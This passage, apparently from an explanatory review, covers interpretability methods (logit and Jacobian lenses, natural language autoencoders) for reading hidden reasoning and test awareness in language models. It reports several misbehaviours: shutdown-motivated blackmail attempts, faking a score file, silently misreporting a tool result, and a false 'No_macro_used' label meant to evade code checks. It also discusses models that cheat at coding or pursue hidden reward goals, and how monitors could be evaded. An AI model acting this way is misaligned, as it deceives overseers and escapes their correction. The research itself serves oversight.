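| Second addend | 6 | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first addend is also strong in the first few dots, and the second appears later in the row. A Jacobian lens, another way of reading activations as words, showed all three values in the same places at nearly the same rates.

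The sum is the least surprising of the three, because layer 59 is almost the last layer and at the answer position the model is about to write "80" anyway. The addends are better evidence of hidden calculation because the model never writes them.

When DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, both addends usually still appeared but the sum did not. Brauer and colleagues infer that the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them. A missing sum is partly to be expected when the answer is wrong, but the addends show that recall had succeeded. On questions about capitals, however, the capital's name decoded less often when the answer was wrong (48%) than when it was right (58%), so the model sometimes failed at recall itself.

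### Swapping the filler states between questions

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the filler positions hold by copying their contents from one question to another. In every layer, attention reads two vectors from each earlier position: a key, which helps set the weight that position receives, and a value, which carries the information it passes on. Models store these vectors in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The researchers ran the model on a donor question and a target question, copied the donor's cached vectors at the filler positions into the target's run, and looked at the next token.

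For example, the correct answer to the target question might be silicon's atomic number plus 62, which is 76, and the correct answer to the donor question might be tungsten's plus 62, which is 136. After the transplant, the prompt still contains the silicon question, but the cached vectors for the dots come from the tungsten question. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the ranking of possible next tokens. The dots are identical in both prompts, so their cached vectors must contain information specific to the donor's question.

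Rank is a sensitive measure, however, and the token in 11th place may still have a tiny probability. A stricter measure is how often the model writes the donor's answer, which it did in 13% of pairs. The rate was 22% among pairs where the model had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong. The filler could still matter a good deal despite these low rates, because the model can also read the target's question directly, which contradicts the transplant.

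On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6%. Most of the changes therefore disrupted the calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

A third test checked whether the positions where the lens finds an addend are the ones that affect the model's answer. The researchers paired two-fact questions that differed only in the first element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. With 50 dots there were 53 filler positions, and transplanting all of them moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first addend decoded in more than 15% of questions moved it up 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it 12 places. The second addend gave similar results with 16 positions. This is good evidence that the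 lens identifies the positions the model uses.

What the transplant carries is less clear. Both questions in a pair contain the same second number, so the donor's cache may hold its finished sum as well as its first addend. Pairs with different second numbers would distinguish the two. For example, the donor question could ask for tungsten (74) plus carbon (6), while the other question adds oxygen (8). If the transplant carries tungsten's 74, the model should answer 82, which is not the answer to either original question.

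### Recovering the numbers without labels

In all these tests the researchers knew which numbers to look for. To find out what an overseer could recover without that knowledge, Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline that needs no labels and no training:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer and filler position. Each vector has about 7,000 numbers.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the layers, which gives each of about 129,000 tokens a probability. Then subtract the token's average probability at that layer and position over all the questions, because some tokens, such as formatting, score highly everywhere.
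3. Add up each token's remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give this list to a second language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

If P(t | ℓ, i) is the lens probability of token t at layer ℓ and position i, and P̄ is its average over the questions, the score from the second and third steps is

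S(t) = Σℓ,ᵢ [P(t | ℓ, i) − P̄(t | ℓ, i)]

One list began with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and had "5" and "uranium" further down. A judge with some knowledge of chemistry could conclude that the model was adding the atomic numbers of neptunium (93) and boron (5).

The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brauer and colleagues scored only the questions that the models answered correctly, and counted a success if the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the relevant kind or the judge's top two guesses. When a question required adding two facts, both addends had to be in the top two.

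| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Recovery ranges from 35% to 85% without a judge and from about 82% to 94% with the better judge. Training a model to reason in writing does not seem to make the numbers harder to find, at least when the model is not allowed to write any reasoning. In Kimi K2.5, both addends were among the top two numbers in 81% of the two-fact questions it answered correctly.

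An overseer would still need some prior knowledge. The averages in the second step come from hundreds of questions in the same format, which an overseer wouldn't have for a single unusual prompt. On the addition tasks, the judge's instructions also specified how many numbers to find. The subtraction can make decoding worse when the filler consists of numbers, because it may remove the numbers the judge is supposed to find. On the two-fact task with ten counting tokens, Haiku named both addends within ten guesses in 91% of cases without the subtraction and 79% with it.

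### Does the judge read or guess?

To check whether the judge was just guessing from what such tasks usually involve, Brauer and colleagues gave it the token list from a different question on the same task. Its accuracy fell to around 1%, so that accuracy depends on having the tokens from the question being judged.

Two further controls used Sonnet as the judge on the two-fact task. Removing every token except the numbers cut its success rate from 82% to 36% on DeepSeek V3, about the same as with no judge, and from 90% to 73% on Kimi K2. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct addends with random numbers cut it to 39% and 28%, respectively. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list and uses the words to decide which are right.

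That is mostly fair, but 39% is far too high for chance. In those cases the judge must have inferred the numbers from other tokens, most likely the names of elements. Those names appear in the question, where any reader could find them, so Sonnet's 82% overstates how much hidden calculation the pipeline exposes on this task.

The system of equations is the cleanest test because its variable names are nonsense and its numbers are random, so the judge has nothing to infer from and adds almost nothing. The intermediate value, such as 79 in the example above, is not in the prompt, but it is among the top two numbers in 82% of the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. When another number ranks first, it is the next value in the chain 67% of the time and unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time.

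### What this readout cannot reach

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to the conditions they chose, in which the hidden steps are single numbers or names and neither model had any reason to hide them. No single token names an intention to deceive, though they suggest that a capable judge might infer one from related words in the list. They leave open whether decoding would still work if a model chose its filler strategically or learned to make its activations look like harmless ones.

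The pipeline detects only information that the output layer can translate into tokens. It misses computation in the attention patterns and in residual stream directions that do not affect any token's score. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation, so its agreement with the logit lens does not show that the two found all of the computation.

The method also needs the model's internal activations, so outside researchers cannot test it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models. Baherwani and colleagues found some of the largest gains from filler tokens in closed models like these. The developers of those models could run the pipeline, but the published evidence comes from open models.

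Future models may use filler more heavily if developers train them to. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that training can turn fixed blocks of filler tokens into an effective workspace for reasoning. The values in such a workspace might not be as readable as those in DeepSeek V3, which was not trained to use filler this way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that methods for reading a model's internals are in general not ready to replace reading the chain of thought, and probably will not be soon. Brauer and colleagues propose their method as a complement to monitoring behaviour.

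A model might also use ordinary sentences as filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do something like this by giving it pairs of questions and rewarding it for moving its work on the second question into its reasoning about the first. The model found easier ways to raise its reward, such as padding the first piece of reasoning to make the second look short. Deleting the padded reasoning did not lower the model's accuracy on the second question, so that reasoning contained no hidden work that helped answer it.

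## Reading silent reasoning as words with the Jacobian lens

A model can also calculate while it writes ordinary sentences. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence. But at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the researchers could read "arithmetic" and "math" from the model's lower layers, then "nine" and then "seven" from higher ones. In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

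The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which, like the logit lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. It needs no labels, so they did not have to specify in advance that they were looking for a nine.

### From a small change to a list of words

The lens is based on what the model would become more likely to write if an activation changed slightly. Let xₜ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let zₛ be the final-layer vector at position s, which is either t or a later position. Adding a small vector δ to xₜ shifts zₛ by roughly

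Δzₛ ≈ (∂zₛ/∂xₜ) δ

The matrix ∂zₛ/∂xₜ is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of zₛ per unit of change in the j-th number of xₜ. The matrix differs between prompts and between pairs of positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text and over all pairs with s ≥ t:

Jℓ = average of ∂zₛ/∂xₜ

To read an activation x, they multiply it by Jℓ and apply the model's own output layer:

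lens(x) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓ x))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the output matrix with one row per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows why the averaging matters. In a question about legs, pushing an activation towards "spider" might raise the score of "spider" by 2 and the score of "eight" by 3. In a story set in an attic, the same push might raise "spider" by 3 and "web" by 3, and in a text on pest control it might raise "spider" by 1 and "spray" by 3. A lens built from the first text alone would rank "eight" above "spider". Averaged over all three texts, "spider" scores 2, while "eight", "web" and "spray" score 1 each. The average ranks the word that the activation generally stands for above words that the push raises in only one text.

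### Why the other lenses miss the middle step

The logit lens is the special case in which Jℓ is the identity matrix, so it leaves every vector unchanged even if layers use different formats. The tuned lens, another earlier method, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a question with the middle step "Mars" and the answer "red". They number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, without showing "Mars" first.

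Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains this skipping in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A map fitted to predict the final output picks up whatever correlates with it, including conclusions that the model reaches only in later layers. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change to the activation that is too small to trigger those later steps, so it mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

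On six sets of prompts with known middle steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the middle step more reliably than either alternative. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step questions and by a larger one on tasks such as rhyme and the order of operations. For the sum in the copying experiment, the logit lens also found "nine" and "seven". It missed only the earlier "arithmetic" and "math", so the main result does not depend on the Jacobian lens.

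*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, reports a small independent comparison of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

### How often the hidden sum appears

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the copying experiment with many expressions and several Claude models. The answer reached the top of the list in a substantial share of trials when the prompt included the side task, and almost never when it didn't. Larger models tended to have a higher share. In a related test, the answer ranked among the top five words somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials. That rate fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on something else, such as citrus fruit.

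These counts are lenient, because a single appearance at any token is enough, but the near-zero rate without the side task makes chance an unlikely explanation. Mentioning the expression in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, and forbidding the model to think about it made little difference. Of these wordings, only calling the expression irrelevant made the answer appear much less often.

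The copying experiment shows only that the answer, "seven", can be decoded, because the model never had to use it. Swaps on other tasks test whether models use what the lens finds.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Each row of the matrix W · Jℓ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors and use them to exchange one concept for another. If v₁ is the vector for "spider" and v₂ the vector for "ant", they put the two side by side in a matrix V and compute

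c = V⁺x

x′ = x + V(c̃ − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and using it accounts for the overlap between the two vectors. The pair c measures how much of each vector is in the activation x, and c̃ is the same pair in reverse order. If c is (5, 1), the coefficients in the new activation are 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant", and everything else in x stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, but after the swap it answers 6. On 50 such questions, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

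The vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. If so, swapping the middle steps and swapping the answers should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle steps took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude, but on some prompts in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, he found that the two swaps worked about equally well. Swapping the middle step may therefore still change the answer directly for some questions or models.

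Longer calculations give stronger evidence. The middle steps of "(4+17)*2+7=" are 21 and 42. Replacing 21 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. This is what we would expect if later layers continue the calculation from the replaced step. The lens also showed "doubled", and swapping that for "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form that the lens cannot read.

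The evidence for planning is weaker. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When "fight" was replaced with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, as it should if the model chooses earlier words to fit a planned rhyme. But this is only one couplet, and the swap was made at every token, so "light" may have suggested "morning" just before the model wrote it. The result therefore does not show that a plan at the line break shaped the line.

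The swaps also work better for some subjects than others. In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed in all 48 number-word trials at normal strength. "Nine" and "seven" in the copying experiment are number words, so the best-known example of the lens comes from the category with the weakest causal evidence. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or its working representation of them doesn't line up with the vectors for those tokens.

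### Inside and outside the J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and many different combinations of them add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues get a more informative breakdown by allowing only a few vectors, all with positive weights:

x ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

The sum usually has at most 25 vectors, and an algorithm called gradient pursuit searches for the combination closest to the activation x. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a short sum can express exactly. For any other activation, the sum is its J-space part, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

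The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, about 25 vectors typically improve the fit more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions explain. *J-Space* warns against reading this as a share of the model's information, because a small component can have a large effect.

To compare the two parts, the researchers first built a representation of each concept without using the lens. For the first test, they averaged the activations on requests such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the variance of these vectors was in the J-space. The model then had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. A swap succeeded if the replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers. The second test used two-step questions, and the researchers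 represented the middle step with probes. These had 10% to 15% of their variance in the J-space. A swap in this test succeeded only if the answer that matched the replacement became the model's most likely answer.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
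| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 59% and 5% figures measure what the model can report. The right-hand column matters more for silent reasoning, and the contrast there is weaker, because the part outside the J-space still changed more than a quarter of the answers. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, so most of the influence passes through the J-space.

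In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that part of this result may follow from how the lens works. The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect it to find influential ones. This explains the results of the naming test better than those of the two-step questions. The researchers chose the vector for "spider" because it makes the model write "spider", which does not guarantee that later layers will use it to look up how many legs a spider has.

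### Emptying the J-space

If multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, emptying the J-space should hurt such reasoning more than it hurts routine text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers, but kept the vectors for words that the model was about to write. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

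The same ablation hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This suggests that the written chain of thought can hold some intermediate results that the model would otherwise keep in the J-space. If so, a lens would be most useful when the model writes out the fewest steps.

Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. Performance on translation and trivia questions fell below that of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5, although neither task obviously needs several hidden steps. They also suggest defining "automatic" processing as processing that does not depend on the J-space, but this would make the claim that only automatic processing bypasses the J-space true by definition.

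Some information affects the output without passing through the representations that the lens reads. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 normally names Gabriel García Márquez. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those representations, the model named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the length of each line. It broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the line length or for something that depended on it, and swapping them changed the answer only in those cases.

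If silent reasoning uses representations of what the model could say, then training a model to say different things when interrupted should also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted in the middle of a task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second test, of hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such vectors raised it only to 0.23.

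### "Fake" in three alignment tests

The researchers also used the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown notice, all before the model had written anything. The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, a sign that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

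Gurnee and colleagues then removed the vectors for 28 tokens of this kind, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. In most runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The researchers report no comparison with unrelated vectors removed, so general disruption to the model may account for some of the 13 attempts. Because the model wrote down its suspicion in 71% of runs before the vectors were removed, a reader of the chain of thought would usually have known about it without the lens.

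The lens adds more when the text omits something important. During an audit before its release, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, interprets "realistic" as a likely sign that the model meant the false data to look plausible. That reading is reasonable, but a list of words does not show how the words relate to each other or whom they are about. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised an artificial scenario, when Opus 4.5 correctly suspected that some search results were an attempt to manipulate it, and when Opus 4.6 was making up a software bug. An overseer who saw only that word could not tell whether the model was suspicious or dishonest.

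A word can also appear in the readout because the model is imagining something. When Sonnet 4.5 was shown some JavaScript and asked to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout. The output of a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, barely changed. The model seems to have added the idea of Python to the J-space without changing how it represented the code itself.

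Models with known flaws allow a more systematic check. One was first trained on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fraud", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of this model's answers, but almost never in a comparison model. However, many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect what the model had read about, as well as any disposition to cheat.

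Another model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in its Jacobian lens readouts even on unrelated requests, such as a multiplication problem, but never in the comparison model's readouts. This is the clearest practical advantage of the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, which showed neither word.

### Is it one workspace?

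Gurnee and colleagues borrow the name "global workspace" from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes share information through a small common store. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their results do not show whether it is conscious.

In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see close parallels, including the limited capacity and the use of one representation for many tasks. They also point out that a transformer has no feedback loops within a forward pass, and that 25 active concepts is many more than the three or four that most estimates give for human working memory. The figure of 25 may overstate what the J-space can hold, since many of the words overlap in meaning. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once across all the middle layers, and one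 or two in any single layer.

Butlin and his co-authors accept that the lens finds some representations that the model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system. One group might be useful for arithmetic and another for creative writing, each with its own mechanism and little influence on the others. This matters for monitoring because, if there are several such systems, good results on geography questions are weak evidence that the lens would pick up a plan to deceive.

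Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, the most important outside support so far. He doubts that all the finer details will hold in other models, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He thinks it will mainly help auditors come up with explanations to test.

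Gurnee and colleagues likewise do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space, and they warn that a misbehaviour could become so well practised that the model carries it out without using the J-space.

### Words that take more than one token

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can't show the full name of a concept that needs several tokens. "Blackmail" showed up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A person can often guess the rest, but swaps on such fragments mostly fail.

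As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before that word, and averaged the model's activations at that point. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot in general. On two-step questions, this lens found middle steps of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. Using the template lens to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

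A version called the "oracle lens" trains a model to propose whole phrases whose template vectors add up to the activation. In the blackmail test on Haiku 4.5, it produced "personal leverage over him" at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off. That phrase shows how the concepts are related, which a list of words containing "leverage" does not. The oracle lens requires training two more models, and its phrases explain on average only 31% of the variance in the activations, after a correction that puts all directions on the same scale.

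## Translating activations into sentences to find unspoken beliefs

The Jacobian lens reads an activation as a list of separate words, without showing how they are related. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release to explain odd behaviour and to look for suspicions that the model did not put into words.

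### From a vector to English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h where a token's vector would normally enter the network, and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and outputs R(z), a prediction of h. It has the target's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final linear step that converts its own activation into R(z).

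Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

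The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation h from the explanation z. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words in a series of discrete steps. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement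 learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier writing style, then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

The two models could still have developed a private code inside normal-looking sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

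### A mouse instead of a rabbit

The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet that had revealed a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The explanation of the activation at the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a line ending in "rabbit". It also quoted text that was not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer."

To find out whether the model used this plan, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

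Δ = R(z edited) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α is relative to the length of the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers acknowledge that the vector might make "mouse" more likely everywhere, because the edited text contains that word. In their published example, "a starving rabbit" becomes "a ferocious mouse", but neither adjective clearly suits one animal better than the other, so the change is not evidence of backward planning. They also replaced the newline activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier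 study had located the plan. The NLA for Opus may therefore read a layer where the plan is visible but has less influence on the output.

### A calculator that returns 492

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript could see that the two numbers differed, but not why the model had ignored the tool.

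According to the NLA's explanations, the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool, and went back to that answer afterwards. An attribution graph, which provides an independent check because it doesn't rely on the verbaliser's output, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and at the final answer the model attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's.

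Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph does not test that interpretation, although an overseer would probably care more about whether it is right than about where the 491 came from.

### Reasoning about an unmentioned grader

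During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model's text did not explain the line. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post on the model's system card, quotes the verbaliser's description of the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". A text monitor could have caught the false label by comparing it with the code. The verbaliser's output also includes a motive, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no intervention that would test it.

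In a simpler test, the system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. According to the explanations of its activations, the model knew about the reward, suspected an alignment test, and had not yet chosen between odd and even.

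The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the end of the formula and steered the model with the resulting vector, averaged over five explanations. The share of odd answers rose more than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This is better evidence than the mouse example because the edit did not include the answer it produced.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice but not that it must be a belief. The vector may have the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. Small changes to the prompt also altered the original behaviour, which did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

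### Fifty tokens per transcript

Among unspoken beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues most systematically examined the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, where the Jacobian lens had shown "fake" in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test. The explanations for one such response included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

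To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response, leaving out tool calls, and had the verbaliser explain the activation at each one. A grader model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark. If at least one did, the transcript counted as showing awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

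Counting any one of 50 makes the measure very sensitive to false alarms. If each explanation independently has a chance q of one, the chance for the transcript is

P = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

If q is 0.1%, P is 4.9%. If q is 3%, P is 78%, so 97% agreement alone would not be reassuring. The results on real use are more reassuring. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, the measure counted two as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

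The researchers treated this 4% as a rough noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

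On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The written suspicion is only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss it. But the suspicion was also missing from the explanations at tokens right next to it. A model may therefore suspect a test, and even write that it does, in a transcript with no positives.

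Reading every token would reduce the sampling problem, but it would require generating a lot of text. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so 50 explanations take about 25,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Do the manipulations show a belief?

In the experiments on hidden sums, the researchers knew that the answer was "seven" and could look for it. But nobody has a record of what Opus 4.6 believed about its situation, and asking it afterwards would not provide one, because it might realize only then that it had been in a test, or might answer dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether their measure of that belief changed accordingly.

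One such change was from evaluations to real use. In another, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise. In the third, the researchers steered the model with a vector, the difference in activations between a prompt announcing a test and a matched control. On six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added this vector and fell when they subtracted it.

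Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state representing benchmark formatting, or just an artificial prompt, would have changed in the same way. The grader's criteria make this a real possibility, because one of the explanations it counted as showing awareness of being tested reads "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a benchmark problem without concluding that it is being tested.

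The realism edits and the comparison with real use both change the prompt's format along with the model's likely belief. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the researchers add the idea of a test at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so a rise in the measure may show only that the verbaliser can report what they added.

Together, the manipulations are good evidence that the NLA picks up a representation that tracks signs of a test and that the text omits. They do not show that the model acts on this representation as it would on a belief. Results in the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggest that such representations do influence behaviour. When Anthropic inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, while other evaluations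 changed little. But the card also raises the possibility that the model recognises misuse partly by asking "is this a test?", in which case it would ask the same question in real use.

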